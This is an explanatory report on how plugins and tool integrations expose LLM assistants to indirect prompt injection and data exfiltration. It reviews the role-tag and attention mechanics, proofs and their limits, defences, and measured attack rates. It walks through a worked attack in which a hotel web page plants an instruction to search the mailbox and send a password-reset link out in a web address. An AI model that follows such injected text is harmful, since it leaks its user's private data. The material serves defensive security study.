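# Why plugins and tool integrations make language model assistants easier to attack: instructions and data in one channel, and the privacy risks

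## How an assistant uses plugins, and what an attacker can reach

A language model assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that uses a large language model to answer requests in ordinary language. On its own, the model can draw only on its training data and what the user types. A plugin connects the assistant to an outside service, so that it can search a mailbox, open a web page, book a table or edit a file. Companies have called such connections plugins, Actions, connectors, apps and MCP servers. In this report, "plugin" means any of these, and a "tool" is a single function of a plugin, such as "search mail".

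Plugins make an assistant both more useful and easier to attack because the model reads the user's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. When a plugin fetches a web page or an email, it adds text to that stream that a stranger may have written. If the model follows an instruction in that text, and the assistant can also read private data and send information out, the stranger may be able to steal the data even if every plugin works as designed. How likely this is depends on parts of the system that most users never see.

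### What the model reads

Software first splits text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. The model uses the sequence of numbers so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A long answer takes hundreds of these rounds.

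The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next output. It usually starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the assistant's developer that the user does not normally see. The earlier messages in the conversation come next, followed by the new one. If the product stores memories (notes about the user from past chats), it adds those to the context as text too.

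The software puts a role tag before each piece of text to show whether it comes from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. The tags are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. Developers train their models to give more weight to an instruction after a system tag than to one after a tool tag. Because this behavior is learned, only experiments can show how reliable it is.

### One request, step by step

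An assistant might have two plugins, a web reader that fetches a page when given its address and a mail plugin that can search, read and send email. This set-up is modest by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* lists Gmail, Slack, Notion, GitHub and a calendar as everyday additions to ChatGPT. The user asks the assistant to find Maria's email about the conference and check whether the hotel she linked to has a room on Thursday.

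*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes how the first ChatGPT plugins added text to the model's context before the user typed anything. Each plugin came with a manifest, a short file containing one description of the plugin for people and another for the model. A second file listed the plugin's functions and briefly described each function and each piece of data it expected. When a user switched the plugin on, ChatGPT gave the model the description written for it and the list of functions. The travel site Kayak used the same wording in both descriptions, but the format allowed them to differ, so a user could approve a plugin based on one description while the model received another.

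The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to plugins, follows the same pattern. The assistant's software requests a list of tools from the plugin's server. In the working draft of the MCP specification, each entry has a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema (a formal list of the parameters the tool takes). The tool list can change later. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also read general instructions that the server supplies, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. A plugin's developer can therefore give the model a fair amount of text before the user asks for anything.

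Next the model picks a tool. The MCP draft describes tools as "model-controlled", so the user need not name a plugin or even remember installing it. For the request about Maria, the model writes a short structured passage that names the mail search tool and fills in the search terms. OpenAI noted when it launched plugins that a language model can only emit text, and another process has to act on it. Here that process is the assistant's own software, which recognises the passage as a tool call and sends the request to the mail service.

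Anything the model writes into a parameter leaves the assistant. For Kayak, the model sent travel dates and a departure point, which are fairly harmless, but Iqbal and colleagues note that ChatGPT could also send details the user had not typed, such as their country and state. The loop itself does not limit a text parameter to what the task needs.

The mail service returns Maria's message. The software adds it to the context after a tool tag and runs the model again, and the model can now answer or call another tool. Here it passes the hotel's address from the message to the web reader. The software adds the returned page to the context, and the model writes its answer. The user wrote one sentence, but the context now holds text from the assistant's developer, two plugin developers, Maria, and whoever runs the hotel's website. Failed calls also add text. The MCP draft recommends passing a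 tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself and retry.

The same draft says a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. It also says the software should show the user the parameters before sending them, to prevent "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Both are recommendations ("should"), not requirements ("must"), and products differ in how often they ask the user for approval.

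### How a plugin gets into an account

The web reader needs no account, but the mail plugin needs access to the user's, which it usually gets through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another without learning the password. The user presses "Connect" and is sent to the mail provider's sign-in page. The provider lists the permissions the assistant is requesting, called scopes. If the user approves, the provider issues a digital key that works only for those scopes, and the assistant's software attaches the key to every later request. The model does not need access to the key, but its output determines which requests the software sends.

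The permissions an assistant requests, called scopes, can be broad. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reported that ChatGPT asks for a Gmail scope that Google describes as permission to "Read, compose, and send emails". That scope excludes only permanent deletion that skips the trash. Of the Gmail, calendar and contacts scopes, only the contacts scope is read-only. So someone who only wants summaries of their mail still gives the assistant permission to send mail in their name.

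A second control determines when the assistant must ask the user first. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", with "Allow low-risk actions" as the default. These settings help if the software classes a harmful action as needing approval and the user then reads and rejects the request, but they do not narrow the assistant's access. Users seem willing to give up some of the prompts. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 70% of people using its Health plugin let ChatGPT use their connected health data without asking each time. That figure concerns reading data, and under the default setting ChatGPT still asks before emailing such data to another person.

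### From plugins to apps, and back to plugins

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to plugins in March 2023. Expedia, Kayak, Slack, Zapier and others built the first ones, and OpenAI hosted a web browser and a code interpreter itself. By 6 June, Iqbal and colleagues had collected the manifests of 268 plugins. OpenAI then reused the design for Actions, which link a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT configured for a particular purpose) to an outside service. It later added connectors, which linked ChatGPT to services such as Google Drive, and then apps, which can also display interactive elements such as maps inside the chat (OpenAI, 2025). Notebookcheck reported that apps had replaced connectors by December 2025.

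Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented MCP as a way to avoid building a custom connection for every new data source. A service can build one MCP server, and any compatible assistant can use it. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* calls MCP the de facto standard for connecting AI agents to business tools. Developers now also use it to build apps for ChatGPT.

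In July 2026 OpenAI started using the word "plugin" again. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that a plugin is now a bundle that can hold connected apps, "skills" (written instructions for a kind of task), or both, and that ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically when it seems relevant. OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs and their Actions. *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for affected Enterprise workspaces.

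The tool loop has stayed much the same despite the renaming, but plugins can now do more. OpenAI's 2023 browser plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms, and its code interpreter had no internet access. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI added plugins and features that let ChatGPT read health records, send text messages from a Mac, and work on websites where the user has signed in.

### What an outsider can reach

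The attack surface of a system is the set of places where an outsider can put something in or take something out. Every plugin adds to both sides. For the example assistant the additions look like this:

| | What comes in, and from whom | What goes out, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Web reader | Page text, from the site's owner or anyone who can post there | The address of each page, to the site's operator |
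| Mail plugin | Messages and attachments, from anyone who knows the user's address | Search terms, to the mail provider; sent messages, to any recipient |
| Both | Descriptions and error messages, from the plugin's developer | Parameters, to the plugin's developer |

The web reader can also send information out, because a web address can carry extra text and the site's operator sees every address that a visitor requests. OpenAI restricted its 2023 browser to simple fetch requests and said that this reduced certain risks but did not eliminate them.

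A mailbox is also exposed because strangers can send messages to it without permission. Since August 2026, some ChatGPT users have been able to set up tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives. An outsider can trigger such a task by sending an email, even while the user is away, although any action that needs approval waits until the user returns.

Assistants share some data with outside services by design, with no attacker involved. According to OpenAI's help pages, a connected app may draw on the user's conversations and memories to tailor its response, and ChatGPT may use information from an app to shape its web searches. OpenAI also warns that it does not audit or control how the outside services behind custom GPTs store or use the data they receive. These flows are a privacy risk in themselves, and they show how easily text from one connected service can reach another.

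This makes it hard to rate plugins one at a time. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project argues on its blog that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, because users routinely mix tools from several servers and the risk depends on the whole session. It advises treating anything from outside as possibly untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or the developer could have written. The worst combination is private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out in one assistant, which the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta".

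Attackers can take advantage of an assistant through prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person at the keyboard, who might talk a company's customer service bot into revealing its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, which Kai Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read later, such as a web page or an email, and the user is usually the victim. Job applicants have tried a version of this on recruiters' screening software by hiding instructions in white text on a white page. A dishonest plugin can also inject instructions, and before OpenAI launched plugins in 2023, its testers found ways for them to do this and to send fraudulent emails.

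Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon. An attack can involve both, but an injected instruction may ask only for something an assistant ordinarily does, such as forwarding an email. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection when the only thing wrong with a request is who made it.

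Exfiltration means getting private data to someone who should not have it. In the example assistant, some of that data is already in the context: the current conversation, any files the user has uploaded, and any stored memories the software has added. The model could copy these straight into a parameter. To reach the mailbox, the model must first call the search tool, but the mailbox holds far more, including attachments, invoices, medical appointments and password-reset links for other accounts. The model can also reach older chats if the product lets it consult them.

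Data also moves between these stores. With memory switched on, ChatGPT may retain relevant details from a connected account, and OpenAI warns that disconnecting a Google app does not automatically delete existing chats or saved memories. Disconnecting the mail plugin stops the assistant from reading the mailbox, but anything it already copied into a chat or memory stays there until the user deletes it separately.

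## Why a language model has no separate channel for instructions

When the example assistant looks up Maria's hotel, the model applies the same arithmetic to every token in its context, whoever wrote it. Nothing in that arithmetic guarantees that the model will follow the role tags. Several researchers argue that this makes prompt injection impossible to rule out completely, though some of their papers prove less than their titles suggest.

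### From tokens to a tool call

The model first looks up each token of its input in an embedding table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The word "send" has one row, so the model fetches the same numbers whether the word came from the user, from Maria or from the hotel's website.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, measured how much vocabulary instructions share with ordinary messages. They compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages, using the tokenizers of three open models. Between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the messages. An attacker can therefore write an instruction in everyday words, and no single token identifies who wrote it.

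The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at every position with information from earlier positions. Each layer runs many copies of the operation, called heads, side by side. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, give the formula for one head at the last token, where the model computes its next output:

output = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

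Here q is a "query" vector made from the last token, and K and V hold a "key" vector and a "value" vector for every token in the context. Multiplying the query by a key gives a score for how well the two match. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add to 1. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

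Suppose, with invented numbers, that the context held only three tokens, from the user, Maria's email and the hotel's page, with scores of 2, 1 and 2. Softmax gives them weights of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, so the hotel's token counts as much as the user's. If the page's owner found wording that raised its score to 4, its weight would rise to 0.84 and the user's would fall to 0.11. Real contexts hold thousands of tokens, and a high weight in one head does not mean that the model will obey the text. But the formula sets no limit on how much of the weight a stranger's text can take. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) points out that the score between two tokens has no term for where either came from.

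Pant and colleagues write the same sum in two parts:

output = Σ (weight × value) over trusted tokens + Σ (weight × value) over untrusted tokens

The second part disappears only if the model gives the hotel's page no weight, and then it could not use the page to check whether a room is available on Thursday.

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers of 64 heads, so it computes this sum 5,120 times for each new token. The vector from the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. When the model calls the mail plugin, it generates the tool's name, the recipient's address and the body of the message from vectors to which the hotel's page may have contributed.

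The model can still detect the source of a text. Tokens that follow a role tag can attend to it, so from the first layer onward the vectors for the hotel's page can contain information about the tool tag. The page also cannot alter the vectors of the system prompt, which comes before it, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The last position can attend to both the system prompt and the page, and training determines how much the information about the tag affects the result there.

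### What databases and processors do differently

Engineers have dealt with this kind of flaw before, mostly by giving commands a separate channel. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the flaw back to early payphones, which used a 2600 Hz tone to tell the exchange that a call had ended, and sent it on the same line as the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, and people used it to make free calls until phone companies moved the signals off the voice channel.

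The best-known case in software is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to send commands to a database. A careless shop website might build a command by pasting the customer's name into SQL text. If the "name" contains a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the database reads the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest as a command. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a blank in it and supplying the name separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so it treats anything in the name as a name, even if it looks like SQL.

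Processors have a similar protection. A program's code and data share the same memory, and for decades attackers broke into computers by overfilling a data area with bytes that the processor then ran as code. In 2003 AMD introduced a hardware setting that marks regions of memory as non-executable. The processor will not run bytes in a marked region, whatever they contain. This blocked the simplest attack and, together with other defences, made break-ins much harder, though attackers learned to string together pieces of code that the processor was already allowed to run.

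Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps data separate from instructions in a database query. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous because it can lead people to expect a similar fix. He argues that a database does different things with instructions and data, whereas in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to give it less authority, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between data and instructions.

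David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks no such repair will fully work. He therefore advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. He likes the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant that has just read a stranger's web page would then lose the power to search the user's mail. He says a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

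The remark about next tokens describes what the model produces, and it doesn't rule out a learned boundary between instructions and data. A model that only predicts tokens can still learn to predict different ones after different tags. The NCSC post does show that the boundary depends on learning. It also forecasts that prompt injection "may never" have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has, but showing that no such fix can exist would require a proof.

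### The inseparability theorem

Pant and colleagues offer one. They start from a property they call semantic-faithful control. A model has it if certain decisions (whether to refuse, call a tool, route a request or write to memory) depend only on what the untrusted text means and never on how someone encoded it. Adding a string of meaningless characters to the hotel's page, for instance, must not change whether the model sends an email. The theorem states that nothing inside the model can guarantee this property under three conditions:

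- Instructions and untrusted content pass through the same representations and the same attention.
- The architecture has no barrier between them that an outsider's text cannot alter.
- The decisions in question come out of that shared computation.

The proof begins by asking how well even an ideal observer could tell the source of a piece of text from the model's representation of it. The answer depends on the total variation distance, TV, between the representations of trusted and untrusted text. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

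½(1 − TV)

This is a standard result in statistics. The observer's best strategy is to name whichever source produces the observed representation more often. This guess is wrong when the other source produced it. The two distributions overlap by 1 − TV, and each source accounts for half the cases, which gives the factor of ½.

If TV is 0.98, which would be very good separation, the error is ½ × 0.02, or 1%, so the observer would misjudge about 10 passages in 1,000. That might be tolerable if web pages arrived at random, but an attacker can try many wordings, looking for one the observer misjudges, and send only that one. Pant and colleagues allow for this with a second bound, in which the attacker chooses the untrusted text to make TV as small as possible. They expect, but do not prove, that the error rises towards ½, no better than a coin toss, as the attacker's resources grow.

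The rest of the proof has two steps. First, untrusted tokens contribute to the attention sums that lead to a tool call, so a misjudged passage can affect the outcome. Second, developers can train a model on only finitely many wordings, but there are infinitely many ways to encode the same meaning, so good behavior on the training wordings cannot guarantee good behavior on the rest.

Trusted and untrusted text overlap in the embedding table, which is unsurprising because a word has the same row whoever wrote it. But a tool call depends on the internal states many layers later, after the model has mixed in the tags and the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues assume that the two kinds of text overlap in those states as well. They argue that a model with fully separated states could not process both kinds in one space. This does not follow, because a model could reserve one direction in the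 space for a token's source and use all the others for its meaning.

The paper also compares the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, on 300 system prompts and 300 user messages. The difference between the two groups, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, was 0.61 at the bottom layer, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the top. The paper interprets these scores as showing that the groups never fully separate. But the scores can't be converted to total variation distance (TV), and two groups can have scores this low, or much lower, without overlapping at all. System prompts and user messages also differ in style and subject, so the scores can't show how the model would represent the same sentence under two different tags.

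Semantic-faithful control requires a model's decisions to depend only on meaning, which is an odd fit for prompt injection. A model that obeyed every injected order, in every possible encoding, would have this property perfectly. A model that refused whenever it met garbled text would lack it but would resist some attacks. The argument also shows only that training on examples does not guarantee the property for wording outside the training set, yet the last step of the proof concludes that the property fails for some such wording.

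The error formula also does not measure how often attacks succeed. A model can mistake a stranger's text for the user's and still refuse to forward a password, or it can identify the source correctly and obey anyway. A 1% error rate in judging sources could therefore go with a much higher or much lower attack success rate. The formula still supports the narrower but useful claim that a developer who relies on training alone has no guarantee, however good the test results look.

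### Tags that an attacker cannot type

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. They assume that trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model in a single stream of tokens, and that the system identifies commands using only the content of those tokens and the model's computation, without a label of origin verified by a trusted component outside the model. Under these assumptions, they argue, an attacker can always forge a command. Any rule learned from content has a boundary, and the attacker controls the content, so some text will be misclassified. A second model that screens the first one's input has the same weakness if it reads the same stream.

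Bhattarai and Vu, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, only sketch a proof. They claim that the forgery works "with non-zero probability", which is a weak claim. A language model gives every token some probability, so even a model that is not under attack could write a harmful tool call, unless the software discards unlikely tokens. The researchers say that training cannot guarantee protection, but they do not claim that it doesn't help or that every system will fall to an attack.

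Both theoretical papers rely on the idea that role tags are ordinary tokens that an attacker can copy, which is true of some systems. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relayed a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about software that converts the typed text of a tag into the special token itself. An email containing the right characters could then appear to end the tool's output and begin a message from the user. Karpathy compared the worst cases to SQL injection, which is an exact comparison for this kind of attack.

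This hole can be fixed in the tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens. The French AI company Mistral documents that its later tokenizers insert role tags as reserved numbers instead of as text. If the tokenizer never produces those numbers from ordinary text, nobody can forge a tag by typing it. The fix still depends on the rest of the application. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) draws attention to the code that assembles the prompt, which determines whether an attacker's forged tags reach the model intact.

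Even a perfect tag only labels the text, and the model must still learn to act on the label. Chen and colleagues built a front end that separated the developer's prompt from the data with reserved tokens and removed anything resembling those tokens from the data. They then trained models to ignore extra instructions planted in the data. Hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. Against a Llama model, attacks that another language model had refined by trial and error dropped from 97% success to 9%. But an attack that used the model's internal gradients to find effective strings of characters still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%, without forging a tag.

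These results date from 2024, and developers have since trained far stronger models in similar ways. Software can still guarantee that a tag is genuine, but the model has to be trained to use it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models often rely on how a text sounds instead of on its tag. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the challenge as making such labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

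### Filters in front of the model

If the model cannot guarantee the boundary, a filter could clean up the text before the model reads it, but one type of filter has a proven limit. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers filters that pass on each prompt, either unchanged or rewritten. It proves that such a filter cannot at once leave safe prompts unchanged, make every result safe, and be continuous, meaning that similar prompts come out similar. The proof assumes that the space of prompts is connected, that is, all in one piece with no gaps.

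The proof is easiest to see on a number line. Suppose the danger of a prompt runs smoothly from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as safe. The filter has to leave prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt doesn't count as safe. At least one prompt on the boundary therefore gets through. If danger also rises steeply enough beyond the boundary, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe after filtering.

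Bhatt and colleagues checked the mathematics in Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line, so the theorem is correct, but it may not describe real filters. Text comes in separate tokens with nothing in between, so the space of actual prompts has gaps everywhere. Many real filters are also discontinuous on purpose. A classifier that blocks everything above a threshold treats two nearly identical prompts completely differently if they fall on opposite sides of it. The paper's own counterexample is a filter that sends every prompt at or above 0.5 to 0, which leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all others safe.

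A version of the result for finite sets of prompts does not require continuity. It shows that a filter which leaves safe prompts alone and makes all the others safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a defect, since a filter that replaces every attack with the same blank message does the same thing. The drawback is that anyone who wants to study the attack must look at the prompt before the filter replaces it.

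One of their experiments shows how much depends on continuity. They mapped the responses of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, onto a grid of prompts that varied in how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority. Of the 82 squares with results, 66 were unsafe. They then calculated what would happen if a filter could shift each prompt to a safer square nearby. Shifts of one square left 55 unsafe, and shifts of up to eight squares left none. The calculation assumed that the filter had the score of every square, which no real filter has. Still, the obstacle in practice is recognising a dangerous prompt, which the trilemma does not address.

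The theorem also gives each prompt a single danger score, regardless of who wrote it. In the hotel example, though, the same sentence may be harmless from the user but an attack from the web page.

### Designs that the proofs do not cover

Bhatt and colleagues exclude changes to the model's training or architecture, hard blocklists, output filters and human review. Pant and colleagues name three architectures their theorem does not cover: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text that connect only through a narrow interface, attention that strictly blocks untrusted tokens from reaching the computation behind security decisions, and a policy engine outside the model that decides whether to allow a tool call. They also exempt permanent origin labels that no text can alter, citing ASIDE, which gives data tokens different vectors from instruction tokens. This last exemption seems too broad,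 because a model can recognise a label perfectly and still obey the labelled text.

Researchers have begun to make attention depend on where a token came from. Zhang and colleagues sort tokens into four classes by origin and subtract a learned penalty from the attention score when the assistant's own tokens attend to untrusted ones. Shilov and colleagues let each head learn how much to reduce its attention to tool output, by multiplying the weight by a number between 0 and 1 before softmax makes the weights add up to 1 again. That number never quite reaches 0, so untrusted text still affects the decision and the theorem's conditions still hold.

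Gates still help considerably. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, an attacking model that learned by trial and error succeeded in up to 97% of attempts against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, without gates and in no more than 10% with them. Attackers with access to the model's internals could still reach 50%, though they needed about three times as much computing power.

Closing the gates completely would satisfy the theorem's exception, but the assistant could no longer read the hotel's page. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their training data by labelling only the injected passage as untrusted and leaving the rest of the document in a permitted class. A real application can identify the website a passage came from, but not which sentence on the page is an attack. If it could identify that sentence, it could delete it.

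A policy engine outside the model avoids the dilemma by letting the model read anything but not act alone. In Bhattarai and Vu's version, the model proposes an action from a fixed list, and an ordinary program allows or denies it according to written rules. One sample rule denies access to confidential data if the latest input was untrusted, unless the user confirms. Under this rule, an assistant that had just read the hotel's page could not search the mailbox without the user's confirmation, whatever instructions the page contained. CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, also places its controls outside the model. The guarantee covers only actions that the rules forbid, so if the user is allowed to send email, the model can still send a harmful one.

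One difficulty in writing the rules remains under any architecture. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) point out in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, outside content sometimes ought to change what an assistant does. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden order, and the right response depends on whether the approval is real. Unless the assistant can check, no fixed rule will handle both real and false approvals correctly, because ignoring all such claims means turning down genuine refunds and accepting them all means paying out on false ones.

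They make this argument informally, but they also tested two of Meta's injection detectors on 8,400 emails. The emails came in pairs that were identical except for one clause, which in one email of each pair claimed an authority the user had not given. The detectors distinguished the two emails about as well as guessing would. Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not have helped them. Similarly, a parameterised query stops a customer's entry from running as a command but does not check whether the entry is true.

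## Why a harmless plugin can leak data through another plugin's output

David C calls a language model a confused deputy, a term that comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the accident as a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler to write debugging notes to. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging notes. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

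Hardy could not find a faulty component. The compiler wrote its notes where the customer asked, and the operating system applied the permissions it had. Checking for the billing file's name would have missed the other sensitive files in the directory, and banning all writes to the directory would have blocked people with a good reason to write there. The problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had both its own permissions and the customer's, and no way to specify which to use.

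Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Customers could then give the compiler capabilities only for files they already had access to. The compiler would hold a separate capability for the statistics file and use it only for statistics.

### Forged requests on the web

Web browsers later had a similar problem. When a customer signs in to a bank's website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that identifies the customer, and the browser attaches it to later requests to the bank. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious site makes the visitor's browser send the bank a request, such as a money transfer. If the browser attaches the cookie as usual, the request appears to come from the signed-in customer. Security engineers call this kind of permission ambient authority because it applies to every request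 without anyone choosing to use it.

An assistant with a web reader and a mail plugin can be confused in the same way. Suppose the hotel's page contains a hidden instruction to search the mailbox, and the model follows it. The assistant's software attaches the user's key to the search, so the mail provider receives an authorised request. In 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this kind of attack on ChatGPT, using the WebPilot and Zapier plugins, and called it cross-plugin request forgery.

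The assistant's version can do more damage. A malicious website can make a browser send a request to the bank, but browsers normally stop the site from reading the bank's reply. The assistant puts the mail provider's reply in the same context as the hotel's page, and the model can copy from that reply into the next tool call. Mixing everything in one context also defeats a common defence against forged web requests. The bank puts a secret number in its own forms and rejects any transfer without it. A malicious site cannot read the number, but a model that can read the whole context could fill it in.

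Hardy's remedy is hard to apply inside a language model because the model has no separate parts that a programmer can give different capabilities. In a compiler, for example, one piece of code handles statistics and another handles debugging notes, so each can be given the right capability. For a language model, the controls have to be outside the model, such as rules that drop privileges.

### The lethal trifecta

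To steal data this way, an attacker needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) counts almost any web request as a way to send data out, including one that loads an image. A link also works if the user clicks it.

In the hotel example, the theft could take four tool calls:

1. The mail plugin finds Maria's message, as the user asked.
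2. The web reader fetches the hotel's page, which contains the hidden instruction.
3. The mail plugin searches for a password-reset message and returns it.
4. The web reader requests an address on the attacker's site, with the reset link written into the address.

The attacker then reads the link in the site's log of visits. Neither plugin has a bug. The mail plugin ran two searches and the web reader opened two addresses, as designed. The mail provider sees only a search by an assistant that the user authorised, and the web reader's developer sees only a request for an oddly long address.

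Removing any one of the three ingredients prevents this theft, but not every harm. An assistant with no outbound route could still follow a stranger's instruction to delete mail or give the user a false answer. Even when the whole trifecta is present, the theft fails if the model ignores the instruction. Willison thought there was a "very good chance" that a model would obey, but that depends heavily on the model.

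By June 2025 Willison had collected dozens of reported attacks of this kind on commercial products. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This works when one vendor chooses all the parts of a product, but no single developer can fix a combination of plugins that the user has put together.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a short proof that checking the parts separately is not enough. The proof starts with a set of capabilities and some rules, each of which says that anyone with certain capabilities also gains another. The closure of a set, written cl, is everything that its owner can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Now take two capabilities, a and b, a forbidden outcome f, and one rule: a and b together give f. Then:

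cl({a}) = {a}

cl({b}) = {b}

cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}

The two capabilities are unsafe only in combination. Likewise, this theft is possible only when an assistant has all three capabilities in the trifecta.

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about this effect for decades. The theorem cannot identify which plugins are dangerous together, because it takes the rule that produces f as given. Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks in which software used several tools, and 42.6% included a step that needed two or more earlier results together. Such steps are common, but most are presumably harmless. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows that a store cannot establish that a customer's selection of plugins is safe by checking each one separately. One approach based on the framework is to check the whole selection against a list of the smallest unsafe combinations,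 which would include the trifecta.

### Counting the paths

If an assistant has u tools that read untrusted content, p tools that read private data and o tools that send data out, the number of possible leak paths is

u × p × o

A leak path combines a tool that reads untrusted content, a tool that reads private data, and a tool that can send data out. One tool of each kind gives one path, two of each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and three of each give 27. If u tools read untrusted content and p tools read private data, adding a tool that can only send data creates u × p new paths, even though the new tool reads nothing private itself. If any of the three kinds is missing, there are no such paths.

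One tool can play several parts. The example assistant needs only three tools:

| Tool | Reads untrusted content | Reads private data | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a web page | Yes | No | Yes, in the address |
| Search and read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes |

Here an instruction can arrive in a web page or an email (u = 2), the private data is in the mailbox (p = 1), and that data can leave in a web address or a sent message (o = 2), which gives four paths. Removing the tool for sending mail leaves two paths, so a web reader and a mail reader are enough for a theft. Removing the web reader instead leaves one path, in which a stranger's email gets the assistant to forward other mail. Willison gives another example of a single plugin that is enough, GitHub's official MCP plugin. It could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, open private code,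 and publish a proposed change containing that code.

The count leaves out the conversation and any stored memories, which the model can read without a tool. Including them as one more private source raises the example assistant's paths from four to eight.

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers for the abilities such a leak requires. They used a language model to sort the tools by description, ran the ones that looked risky, and checked the results by hand. They confirmed that 487 tools could bring in outside content, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Nineteen could do more than one of these, and two could do all three. Nobody would install all of these tools, but combining one of each kind gives about 37.6 million possible paths for a leak, so an attacker rarely depends on any particular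 tool.

Not every path works in practice. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from real tools, nine of them by randomly pairing tools from different servers. They planted instructions in outside content and had Cursor, a coding assistant, read it and act without asking for approval. They tried each chain ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. A Microsoft 365 plugin that could both read and send mail leaked data by itself in three attempts. The chain that always failed required the model to read a web page, look up entries on a work-planning board, and leak them by creating a folder in a music collection. The researchers concluded that attacks work better when the tools have related functions.

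The choice of model mattered even more. On a chain that fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the file in most of theirs. These tests used only three styles of injected instruction, so they do not show how well the two stronger models would resist an attacker who kept adjusting the wording.

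### When the plugin itself is dishonest

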